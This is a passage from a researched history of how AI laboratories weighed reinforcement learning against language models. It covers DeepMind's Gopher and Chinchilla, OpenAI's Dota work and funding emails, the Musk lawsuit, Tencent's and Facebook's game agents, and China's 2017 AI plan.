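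Mallaby suggests that snobbery also played a part. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong review, he writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence", while Sutskever loved OpenAI because it revered engineers. The reviewer thinks DeepMind fell behind because it underestimated scaling laws, the regular improvement of networks as their size, data and compute increase. But DeepMind was willing to use brute force to train AlphaZero. Its researchers seem to have looked down on scaling mainly when it came without a new algorithm, and a bigger text predictor was the clearest example.

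### Gopher, Chinchilla and Gato

On October 26, 2020, Gwern noted that five months after GPT-3, no other laboratory had a comparable model larger than Microsoft's, which had 17 billion parameters. The following month, DeepMind began training Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. DeepMind finished training it in December but did not publish the results for another year. Gwern had expected competitors to be too stubborn to follow OpenAI until it was too late. In a 2022 follow-up, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern wrote that DeepMind and Google Brain were now "prioritizing scaling".

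In March 2022 DeepMind showed that the whole field had been scaling language models inefficiently. The compute needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it is trained on. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A new model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so it needed a similar amount of compute. Chinchilla did better on almost every test. DeepMind concluded that developers should increase a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, and other laboratories soon followed this advice. By then DeepMind was doing some of the most influential research on language models.

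Gato, published that May, was closer to the company's original aims. It was a single network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm, using the same parameters for all 604 tasks. DQN and AlphaZero had needed a separate network for each game. But DeepMind trained Gato entirely by imitation, using the method behind language models. It converted text, images and recorded actions into tokens and trained the network to predict them. RL contributed indirectly, since many of the recordings came from agents that had learned by reward.

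### Rival explanations for the delay

DeepMind finished training its language model Gopher almost two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A belief that text could not lead to intelligence therefore cannot explain why DeepMind had no popular chatbot in 2022, though it may explain why the company had no GPT-3 of its own in 2019.

Google Brain was never known for the RL-first view. Its work had been more commercial than DeepMind's and included completing sentences in Gmail, according to *Google: LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams*. Its researchers had also helped invent the transformer in 2017. Yet OpenAI, which had been about as committed to RL as DeepMind, built GPT-3 and released a chatbot first. The RL-first view therefore can't be the whole explanation, and may not be the main one.

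Caution about releasing products best fits the later part of the delay. DeepMind had its own chatbot, Sparrow, in 2022 but never released it to the public. The LessWrong reviewer says AI companies were generally careful about releasing new models then, and that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. The Mainstream's *Demis Hassabis admits rivals scaled Google's AI breakthrough faster* reports that Hassabis has acknowledged Google was slow to expand the transformer and turn it into products.

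Google had also divided its researchers and computers between DeepMind and Google Brain. Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had a tense relationship around 2017, and Hassabis considered taking DeepMind out of Google with a secret $1 billion pledge from the investor Reid Hoffman, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Pichai merged the two labs and put Hassabis in charge, as Alba and Love (2023) reported. Hassabis says in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution* that pooling resources let Google build the biggest models "rather than having two or three versions around the company". Pichai also said the merger sped up work on Google's Gemini models, in Google's *Building for our AI future*. Both men have an interest in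 presenting the merger as a success. Divided compute also matters less for the years before 2020, when DeepMind could easily have afforded to train a model like GPT-3.

Unsupervised Learning's summary of an interview with Mallaby gives another explanation for why DeepMind missed ChatGPT, that Hassabis spread the company's bets across every promising line of research. Marcus made almost the opposite complaint, that it had bet too heavily on one method. Both can be partly true, because DeepMind had a wide range of projects by 2019 but did not prioritize making a text predictor as large as possible.

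The preference for science over engineering is the hardest cause to separate from the RL-first view, because the same people held both. Hassabis told Mallaby that after ChatGPT, DeepMind had to move "from science to engineering, from research to products", and that this was difficult. If he had cared only about science, language models might still have interested him as a scientific question. They put him off because he believed a machine has to act in the world to understand it. The RL-first view, or at least the part of it about experience, probably delayed DeepMind by a year or two before GPT-3. Most of the delay after that came from Google's caution and the way it organized its research.

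### Recovery, and another slip

In late 2025 Google's Gemini 3 outperformed all its rivals and led OpenAI to declare an internal emergency, according to Fortune's *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Mallaby partly credits DeepMind's "strike teams", groups that managers assign to a specific goal, an idea DeepMind had borrowed from video game development. If he is right, Hassabis's years in games helped Google catch up in language models.

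Google had lost the lead by August 2026. Its next flagship model was late, and it was about six months behind on coding, according to a Semafor report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026). That month Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. People who knew his thinking told Semafor that he had been considering this for at least a year and preferred science to running products. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who worked on the first Atari paper, took over. Oriol Vinyals, who had led the work on AlphaStar, left to help start a new company, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

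SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* declared that DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and blamed poor allocation of compute and the loss of many people from its RL teams. Marcus had complained seven years earlier that DeepMind had too much RL. Laboratories were now using RL to improve language models, and DeepMind's critics thought it had too few people who could do this work. Hassabis was more hopeful, and in the note to staff announcing his move he cited the unreleased Gemini 4 as part of the company's "great progress" with new models, according to Nolan.

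Hassabis now expects AGI to be built on top of large language models. In the Versolexis interview he gave about a 50% chance that something important is still missing, and suggested it might be a world model, a system that learns to simulate its surroundings. DeepMind has also returned to training agents in simulated worlds, nine years after Gaia.

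## What OpenAI staked on reinforcement learning

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose the laboratory that became OpenAI. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had owned DeepMind for over a year by then.

This email and many others became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI published some and Musk's lawyers filed others as exhibits, with each side choosing what helped its case. Many of the emails were also pitches to Musk, at first the largest donor, so their writers had reason to sound confident. They still record what OpenAI's leaders expected from RL and how much hardware and money they asked for as a result.

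### Fear of DeepMind

On December 11, 2015, the day OpenAI was announced, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. He wanted to raise their pay first, and the next day OpenAI added $100,000 to the founding team's salaries of $175,000. It still could not match the largest companies. Wojciech Zaremba, who later led its robotics team, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook.

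In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if the company won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to achieve something within six to nine months that would make talented people take notice.

This rivalry explains OpenAI's hurry better than its choice of RL. But AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol the following month, and after that any laboratory that wanted attention had an obvious example to follow. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research and had visited OpenAI, thought Altman was "all about gaming and beating human champions perhaps motivated by DeepMind", according to PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now*. Greg Brockman testified in 2026 that concentrating on Dota 2 had been his own idea. According to Richard Lawler in The Verge's live coverage of the trial, Brockman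 added that DeepMind was working on a different game but "had nothing" yet, and that this contributed to OpenAI's decision to keep its Dota software private.

### Gym and the first research goals

OpenAI released its first product, a free toolkit called Gym, in late April 2016, as The Next Web's *Elon Musk's OpenAI wants you to train your AI bots* (2016) reported. Gym was a collection of RL environments, including simulated robots, Atari games, Go boards, and small exercises such as adding multi-digit numbers. All of them used the same few commands for starting an episode, sending an action, and receiving the next observation and reward. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), the accompanying paper, explains that the toolkit includes no agent and does not specify how to build one. Researchers could therefore test their own algorithm on a walking robot and on Breakout without writing new interface code for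 each.

In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that supervised learning had advanced through large labelled collections of photographs such as ImageNet, and that the closest equivalent for RL would be "a large and diverse collection of environments". OpenAI was excited about RL partly because it covers every problem that involves a sequence of decisions, from making a robot run to setting prices. The other reason was that OpenAI expected the algorithms behind DeepMind's Atari agents and AlphaGo to work elsewhere, since they made few assumptions about their environments.

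The technical goals that OpenAI (2016) set out that June began with a plan to measure "how well an agent can achieve its user's intended goal" across many Gym environments. This measure is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, with the user's intention added, so OpenAI had in effect adopted that definition to track its progress. Its three projects were a robot that could do basic housework, an agent that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language, and a single agent that could play any game in the collection.

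Sutskever, Brockman, Altman and Musk signed these goals, which fit the claim about order only loosely. Games were one of three projects, and OpenAI planned to work on language at the same time. It expected the language project to need new kinds of learning algorithm, and the games project to need advances in generative models as well as RL. But the plan did start from agents. Even the language project aimed at an agent that would carry out tasks and ask for clarification, and nobody proposed building a very good predictor of text first.

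### "Self play as a key path to AGI"

In June 2017 Sutskever sent Musk the first of a series of fortnightly updates, which began with compute. He attributed 95% of progress to running big experiments quickly, and very little to running many experiments at once. Until recently, he wrote, a large cluster had let a company run more experiments than a university but had not let it run a single large experiment any faster. Engineers had since learned to use hundreds of processors on one experiment, so a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

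Sutskever's main example was Dota. Each Dota experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores, although it trained only a tiny network on the simplified one-against-one game. The five-a-side game would need experiments at least ten times larger. OpenAI had enough ordinary processors, but Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs (graphics chips well suited to training neural networks) within one or two months. He said that without them, OpenAI could not complete its projects "even in theory". Musk replied the next day that OpenAI should find the cheapest way to keep compute from being a constraint.

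Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI", Sutskever argued that agents competing with each other must become more intelligent "without bound", and that self-play therefore gets "something out of nothing". This is the most optimistic form of the sufficiency claim, because the agents supply one another with everything they need to learn. He hoped to get language the same way, and OpenAI was training groups of agents to develop their own language, though he called this work in progress.

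The update was less encouraging about the rapid learning of new games, the project closest to transfer, where he wrote that "we're not where we want to be". He also promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube or do something comparable, such as spinning a pen. OpenAI planned to use hindsight experience replay, an algorithm that learns from a failed attempt by treating whatever the robot achieved as the goal. Solving the cube took more than two years, and OpenAI instead trained the hand with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five.

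### A plan for AGI on $10 billion of hardware

A month later Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer memo, "The business of building AGI". He argued that neural networks had always been the right idea and had only needed modern hardware. Breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, he wrote, because researchers lose track of longer experiments. The speed of the hardware therefore limits what researchers can discover, much as the size of a particle accelerator limits what physicists can discover.

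Sutskever expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it 10,000 times faster after four. Each overnight experiment would then use so much compute that there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation". On this schedule, AGI would arrive between 2023 and 2025.

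The plan required OpenAI to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying them would cost up to $12 million, and running them for a year would cost $5 million to $6 million. Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented the same number of GPUs from Google Brain for AlphaGo. He also wanted to grow the staff from 55 to 200 by January 2020 and get exclusive access to promising new AI chips. He thought OpenAI could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

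Chips got faster much more slowly than Sutskever predicted, and the costs were far higher. OpenAI has since committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud alone, according to GeekWire, although much of that will pay for running products rather than training them. He also predicted that within three years robotics would be "completely solved", AI would prove a long-standing open theorem and consistently win programming competitions, and chatbots would be convincing. By the summer of 2020, convincing chatbots were the closest of these to being achieved, and OpenAI was making progress on them by training on text.

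In the memo, Sutskever listed several ideas that existing RL algorithms lacked, including how to make a system curious and how to use what it learns about one thing to learn another. He trusted that researchers would find these ideas once they had enough hardware, and he expected them to look in simulations full of competing agents.

### The "triggering event"

On August 11, 2017, OpenAI's program beat the professional player Danil "Dendi" Ishutin at one-on-one Dota 2. That evening, Musk wrote to his co-founders that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event."

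The next step was to turn OpenAI, then a non-profit, into an organization that could raise much more money. The idea predated the Dota win. Brockman had reported on July 13 that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and on July 21 Brockman proposed a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018. The win gave them a reason to act, and they used the expected hardware costs to estimate how much to raise. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, noted in late August that Brockman and Sutskever thought the data centre alone would cost about $100 million. She suggested raising between $200 million and $1 billion.

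The talks failed over control. OpenAI's program played a cut-down version of one video game, but the founders were already arguing about who would control its successors. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman told him they feared a structure that could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk ended the discussions within minutes and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

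By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a plan to build custom chips and a massive data centre, and to grow to 900 people by the end of 2020. He wrote that for software OpenAI had "a credible path (self-play in a competitive multiagent environment)", which Dota and AlphaGo had validated. He named AlphaZero and the one-on-one Dota program as the two major demonstrations of working systems in the previous five years.

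"Validated" was too strong, because both results came from two-player zero-sum games, which suit self-play best. Neither showed that an agent could use its skill outside its game. Brockman did acknowledge that deep learning still had limitations that stopped it from learning as much as people do from the same amount of experience, but he said there were only a few.

Josh Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, was less sure. He recalled that at a staff meeting the following month, Musk announced his departure and called him a "jackass" for questioning the safety of racing towards AGI. Achiam testified that "we didn't at the time know what exact technical path would lead to AGI", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

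Still, the Dota program's rapid improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought, according to news from Altman that Zilis passed on in April 2018. Altman also expected to beat Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously difficult Atari game, before long. Dota also helped OpenAI raise money. Gabe Newell, whose company Valve makes the game, gave OpenAI more than $20 million, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2?*.

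### Microsoft declines to pay for Dota

OpenAI had been getting cheap compute since 2016, first from Amazon and then from Microsoft, which agreed to supply $60 million worth for $10 million. Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years. OpenAI used all of the compute in half that time.

In June 2017 Musk called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to ask for more computing power. OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs for Dota, according to court filings reported by GeekWire. Musk told colleagues that Nadella would discuss the request with the cloud team and that it had a good chance of success. After the August win, Altman asked Nadella to support the five-against-five project, which Altman thought would need about $300 million of compute at list prices. He predicted that it would be "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". By comparison,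 the non-profit received less than $45 million in total from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors, according to OpenAI (2024).

Microsoft's managers turned the deal down after calculating that it would cost about $150 million more than the existing contract. Altman then offered to share OpenAI's technology and bring RL to Microsoft's Xbox games business in return for more support. The Xbox team liked the idea, but not enough to cover the $35 million to $50 million of credits OpenAI wanted. OpenAI went to Google for the computing power instead, though its founders had set it up as a counterweight to Google.

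Musk's lawyers gave a simpler account in a later court filing quoted by PC Gamer, in which Musk called Nadella to ask for more discounted compute and "Nadella agreed." The two accounts may describe different stages. Microsoft seems to have helped with the one-on-one project, since Musk thanked Nadella after the win and promised to tell people about the company's help. The documents show that Microsoft refused the far larger request that followed.

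Microsoft's executives also doubted the value of OpenAI's work on Dota. In January 2018 Nadella noted that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was close to a big AGI breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical", and Shum had seen no sign of a breakthrough on his visit. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientist, suspected that OpenAI wanted to show how AI could crush humans, and suggested work on helping people instead. The executives had commercial reasons to be unimpressed, but they were right that the Dota program had no obvious use outside the game.

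### A small project on text

OpenAI's language work began with far less hardware. In April 2017 Alec Radford, with Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever, published a study of a network trained to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. Training took a month on four GPUs. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable during this training, but the researchers found that one of the network's 4,096 units tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. They called it the sentiment neuron. When they fixed its value by hand, the network generated positive or negative reviews accordingly. Learning to predict text had produced a representation of sentiment as a by-product, much as proponents of the RL-first view expected learning from reward to produce perception and planning.

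Two months later, Sutskever's update to Musk had headings for Dota, new games, robotics and self-play, but none for this result, even though he had helped to write it up. He may have covered it elsewhere, or counted it among the "cool smaller projects" he mentioned at the end. It was evidently not yet part of his case for AGI to Musk, the main donor. Musk would have been hard to convince. Brockman testified that when an employee showed Musk an early chat program, Musk called it stupid and missed the point of the demonstration.

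In June 2018 Radford and three colleagues introduced GPT-1, which used the transformer. They pretrained it on about 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned it for each of 12 language tasks. It beat the previous best result on nine of them. Pretraining took a month on eight GPUs. OpenAI Five, announced the same month, was training on 256 GPUs and 128,000 processor cores.

OpenAI's priorities were changing by December 17, 2018, when Altman sent Musk another update. He planned one last Dota tournament against professionals. "After that, we'll call model-free RL complete," he wrote. A few people would then try the one-against-one game again with model-based methods. OpenAI was also "making fast progress on language", and he hoped that within a year it could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot. He thought models trained without labels might show some conceptual understanding.

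Altman's "complete" could mean that OpenAI had solved model-free RL, that it had learned enough and wanted to move on, or both. He was still pursuing agents. He reported progress with groups of agents that built simple structures together, and he promised several demonstrations with the robot hand. But the goal he described for language was now broader than the goal he described for Dota.

OpenAI introduced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as GPT-1, and could continue an opening sentence for several fairly coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. GPT had begun as a small project, while OpenAI Five was the flagship. Pretraining GPT-1 had used about 1 petaflop/s-day of compute. GPT-3 used thousands of times more, and nearly five times as much as the version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions.

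### The capped-profit company and the first billion

Musk had told Altman, in reply to his December update, that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote, and he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant without dramatic change.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company controlled by the non-profit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the first round, and anything above the cap would belong to the non-profit. Altman sent Musk a draft announcement explaining that OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers, and had not been able to raise that much in donations. The draft cited breakthroughs in reinforcement learning, robotics and language. OpenAI Five beat team OG a month later.

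Microsoft invested $1 billion that July for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It supplied 85% of the money from outside partners, which gave it an effective veto over major decisions, according to GeekWire. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, was unimpressed by the cap on profits, pointing out that it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies.

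Scott had changed his mind since 2018. In *Thoughts on OpenAI*, a June 2019 email exchange about why Microsoft needed the deal (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he wrote that he had been wrong to be highly dismissive when OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to see whose RL system could achieve "the most impressive game-playing stunt". He began to take the labs seriously when they used the infrastructure they had built to make language models that Microsoft could not easily copy. Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own version of BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters, even though Google had published the design.

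Scott was more worried about Google than about OpenAI, and he thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. But Nadella later testified that he and Scott chose to invest because they considered OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models more promising than other approaches. Microsoft, which had refused to subsidize OpenAI's Dota project, therefore funded the research that replaced it.

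### What the court decided

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for up to $134 billion, accusing them of betraying the non-profit's mission in order to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Musk testified that he had given $38 million, along with his name and contacts, to a charity. He said that a for-profit arm was acceptable as long as it served the non-profit, and that he had not considered Microsoft's 2019 investment a breach. In his view, OpenAI "looted" the non-profit only later, around the time of Microsoft's much larger investment in 2023.

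OpenAI's lawyers answered that nobody had promised Musk the company would stay a non-profit for ever. In his opening statement, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), William Savitt told the jury that Musk had wanted to own more than half of a for-profit OpenAI, and had stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million during the negotiations. He said Musk really cared about beating Google.

Dota came up repeatedly because it helped to show what Musk had agreed to and when. Brockman testified that Musk supported a for-profit company, especially after the Dota win (Miller 2026). Altman said they had agreed at that point that they needed more money for compute. OpenAI's records show that the win was the one-against-one match of August 2017, though some accounts of the testimony say it was over the world champions or a team of five. Brockman accepted that he could not have phoned Nadella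 himself, but said Altman had also been working to get more computing power.

On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Fortune, 2026). The jurors did not decide the underlying allegations (The Decoder, 2026) or whether Microsoft had helped with any breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). Musk said he would appeal. The case therefore produced a lot of evidence about why OpenAI changed its structure, but no ruling on whether its need for compute justified the change.

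### The end of the robotics team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020, a year after the Rubik's cube results, and moved the team to other projects. The decision became public in July 2021. Zaremba said in a podcast interview that he still believed in the team's approach, and that a company devoted to robots should probably have continued with it. But OpenAI's aim was AGI, and other fields had far more data to learn from.

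He recalled that when they started, they had expected to get very far with RL and data that the system generated for itself. He had come to think that this approach lacked some components, including pretraining. He had spent years testing the sufficiency claim and was now directly retreating from it. His retreat shows that by 2020 OpenAI's leaders preferred to use their compute and their engineers' time on systems that learned from human data. The claim could still be true, because a robotics team with much more compute might have succeeded.

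OpenAI's three original projects were a household robot, an agent that could play any game, and useful understanding of language. Only the language project succeeded, and it did so with a kind of training that OpenAI had not anticipated in its 2016 goals.

### What the language models inherited

Some of what OpenAI built for Dota was useful for language. Scott's email suggests that the most valuable part was the infrastructure for running very large experiments, although he was describing three laboratories together and gave no details of OpenAI's software. People also moved from Dota to language work. Jakub Pachocki, who trained the first Dota bot, was OpenAI's head of research by 2023. OpenAI later used PPO to tune language models to human preferences. But none of the skills the Dota networks had learned went into GPT-3.

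The case for buying more compute did not depend on RL. Most of Sutskever's July 2017 memo is about neural networks in general, and it brings up competing agents only at the end, as the place to look for the missing algorithm. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, told Musk in January 2018 that compute was probably necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. His reason was that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s, and he did not mention reward. Google Brain, which had never bet on RL, had about 100,000 GPUs by OpenAI's estimate.

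But in the middle of 2017 OpenAI had no other project that could make good use of thousands of GPUs. Radford's network processed its reviews one character at a time, which made the work hard to divide among many chips. The transformer largely removed this obstacle, because it can process a whole passage at once in training, but Google's researchers only posted their paper on it on June 12, 2017, the same day Sutskever sent his update. Self-play could already turn computing power into unlimited new training data, so anyone who wanted to make a single experiment a hundred times larger had a reason to choose a game.

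The RL-first view probably led OpenAI to seek large sums a year or two earlier than its language work would have. GPT-3 would have required the same sums by 2020, so OpenAI would probably have adopted some kind of for-profit structure anyway. Without Dota, though, OpenAI might not have been able to train GPT-3 when it did. By then its engineers had spent three years learning to run enormous experiments and had seen a simple method keep improving with more hardware.

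## How other companies and governments responded

After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, Tencent and Microsoft built or bought RL systems of their own. Facebook's leading AI scientist argued that RL was a minor part of intelligence, but the company's researchers still reproduced AlphaGo Zero. China published a national AI plan in July 2017, and several writers have credited AlphaGo with prompting it.

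### Tencent's copies

Tencent, the Chinese company that owns the messaging service WeChat, soon followed DeepMind in building Go programs. Its program Fine Art won a tournament for computer players in Japan in March 2017. A second program, PhoenixGo, used the design of AlphaGo Zero and won the 2018 World AI competition, according to *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019). Tencent released PhoenixGo for free, with a trained network.

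According to the same paper, successful copies appeared only after AlphaGo Zero because the first AlphaGo had learned from hundreds of thousands of games by strong players, and other groups had trouble getting that many. AlphaGo Zero needed no game records, so anyone with enough chips could try to reproduce it. Learning without human data therefore appealed for practical reasons even to people with no opinion about AGI.

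Tencent then turned to its own mobile game, Honor of Kings, in which two teams of five heroes fight, as in Dota 2. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) rates it as simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer abilities and shorter matches. *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Tencent's researchers collected about 500 years of play per day for each hero in a one-on-one version. They halved the value of a reward for every 46 seconds of delay. A victory five minutes away counted for only about 1% of its full value, so the agent had to learn mostly from smaller rewards along the way.

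In 2020 Tencent introduced an agent for the five-a-side game Honor of Kings that could play 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17 in Dota 2. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how the researchers widened the pool in stages. They trained several teacher networks on small groups of heroes, trained one network to imitate all the teachers, and then trained that network further through self-play with mixed teams. A tree search chose the heroes before each match. The full game had 113 heroes, which allows about 1.56 × 10¹⁶ ways to pick ten and split them into two teams.

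The agent won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 matches against top-ranked players. The matches against top-ranked players were a much more thorough test than OpenAI Five's games against the public because there were almost ninety times as many.

Training in stages resembles the order claim on a small scale, but Tencent's stated plans were limited to the game. Its researchers wanted to support every hero, shorten the training, and offer smaller tasks to other laboratories. Tencent later released a research environment called Honor of Kings Arena.

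Tencent was not committed to RL. In *Supervised Learning Achieves Human-Level Performance in MOBA Games* (2020), its researchers reached human level in Honor of Kings without RL, and the game's executive producer co-wrote the paper. RL produced stronger agents, but a company that sells a game can use a good computer opponent regardless of how it was trained.

### What Microsoft built and bought

Microsoft already owned Minecraft, a game in which players explore a landscape, gather materials and build things. Microsoft's researchers turned it into an RL environment called Project Malmo, which they released publicly in July 2016. Minecraft is far more open-ended than an Atari game, so Malmo came closest of these programmes to the order claim's plan of widening an agent's world.

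Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used Malmo to build its best-known offshoot, MineRL, a 2019 competition to train an agent that could mine a diamond. They limited entrants to 8 million steps of practice and gave them about 60 million recorded steps of human play to learn from, but no entrant's agent found a diamond.

In January 2017 Microsoft bought Maluuba, a Montreal start-up, for an undisclosed price (Darrow, 2017, *Microsoft Buys Canadian Artificial Intelligence Startup for More Brainpower*). Microsoft (2017) announced that the next step after speech and image recognition was "machine reading and writing". It valued Maluuba's skill in deep learning and RL for answering questions and making decisions. As an example, it described an office assistant that could read a company's documents and emails to identify its top tax-law experts.

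Maluuba's single goal was to build AGI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft affirms commitment to AI with acquisition of deep learning startup Maluuba* (2017). The company expected to get there through "literate machines", almost the opposite of Hassabis's original plan for DeepMind. Yet the team's most famous result after Microsoft bought the company came from a video game. In June 2017 it achieved the maximum score of 999,990 on the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man by dividing the reward among more than 150 small agents, each responsible for one pellet, ghost or other object. The team became Microsoft's research laboratory in Montreal.

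Bonsai, a start-up in Berkeley, California, sold RL software to factories. Microsoft's investment arm led a $7.6 million funding round for Bonsai in May 2017, and Siemens, ABB and Samsung also invested, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Acquires Startup Bonsai to Build Industrial AI Assets*. Microsoft agreed to buy Bonsai in June 2018, months after Microsoft executives had doubted the value of OpenAI's work on Dota.

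Bonsai had industrial customers and a way to train agents when rewards were sparse. An engineer who knew the machinery, but not AI, broke a task into simpler parts, and the software trained an agent on them in a simulator. Microsoft (2018) reported that a simulated robot arm had learned to stack blocks this way 45 times faster than with a comparable DeepMind method. Engineers at Siemens had used the system to calibrate a machine tool 30 times faster than usual.

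Bonsai thus used human expertise in place of the additional computing power and richer environments that the sufficiency claim relied on. Microsoft later offered the product as Project Bonsai but has since discontinued it.

Covariant, another Berkeley start-up, lasted longer by changing its methods. Pieter Abbeel, an RL researcher who had worked at OpenAI, founded it with colleagues in 2017 to teach robots through RL and imitation. It sold systems that pick items in warehouses. By 2024 it was promoting a large model pretrained on text, images, video and robot data. That August, Amazon hired Abbeel and two other founders and licensed the company's models.

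### Facebook's dissent

Yann LeCun, who set up Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, argued that machines should learn mainly by prediction and compared RL to the cherry on a cake. Facebook's researchers still worked on games. Their first Go program, Darkforest, was built before AlphaGo became famous and learned to predict human players' moves. In 2016 they released TorchCraft, a tool for connecting learning programs to the original StarCraft, and the next year they added about 65,000 recorded games. Their StarCraft program, CherryPi, came sixth in a 2017 competition.

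In 2018 Facebook released the code and trained network for ELF OpenGo, its reimplementation of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind had published its method but not its program, so Facebook's release let outsiders study a superhuman Go player directly. Training took two weeks on 2,000 GPUs, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020), and OpenGo won all 20 of its games against top professionals.

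OpenGo did not lead for long. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) introduced KataGo, which learned about 50 times more efficiently than OpenGo and beat its final network in 246 of 400 games under one set of conditions. OpenGo was still useful to the volunteers behind Leela Zero, another open program, who trained it partly on data from OpenGo's networks.

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought prediction should come first and games were a sideshow, yet the company used more GPU time to copy a Go program than to train RoBERTa, its best-known language model of the period. Facebook did well in language models for a while. RoBERTa, released in July 2019, was an improved version of Google's BERT that matched or beat the best published results on several standard language tests. But it learned to fill in hidden words and could not write long passages, unlike OpenAI's earlier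 GPT-2. Training RoBERTa took roughly five days on 1,024 GPUs, perhaps a fifth of the GPU time Facebook had spent on OpenGo, its Go program.

Meta, formerly Facebook, released its first model the size of GPT-3, OPT, in May 2022, almost two years after OpenAI released GPT-3. Its Llama models led the field in openly available weights, but only from 2023. One of Llama's creators, Timothée Lacroix, had also worked on TorchCraft.

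LeCun's dissent from the focus on reinforcement learning gave Facebook no lasting lead, partly because he wanted machines to learn mainly from video, not text. He left Meta in late 2025 to pursue systems of that kind. The other reason is that a laboratory can prefer prediction to reward without concluding that it should build the largest predictor it can afford.

### Did AlphaGo cause China's AI plan?

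On July 20, 2017, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The goal was to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry: more than 150 billion yuan by 2020 and more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030.

The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, gave the best-known explanation for the Chinese government's AI plan in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that shocked the United States into spending more on science. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top Go player, in China in May 2017, and Lee points out that the plan appeared less than two months later. He adds that Chinese investors responded to the government's call by supplying 48% of the world's venture funding for AI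 in 2017. But the plan cannot explain all of that money, because more than half the year had passed before it came out.

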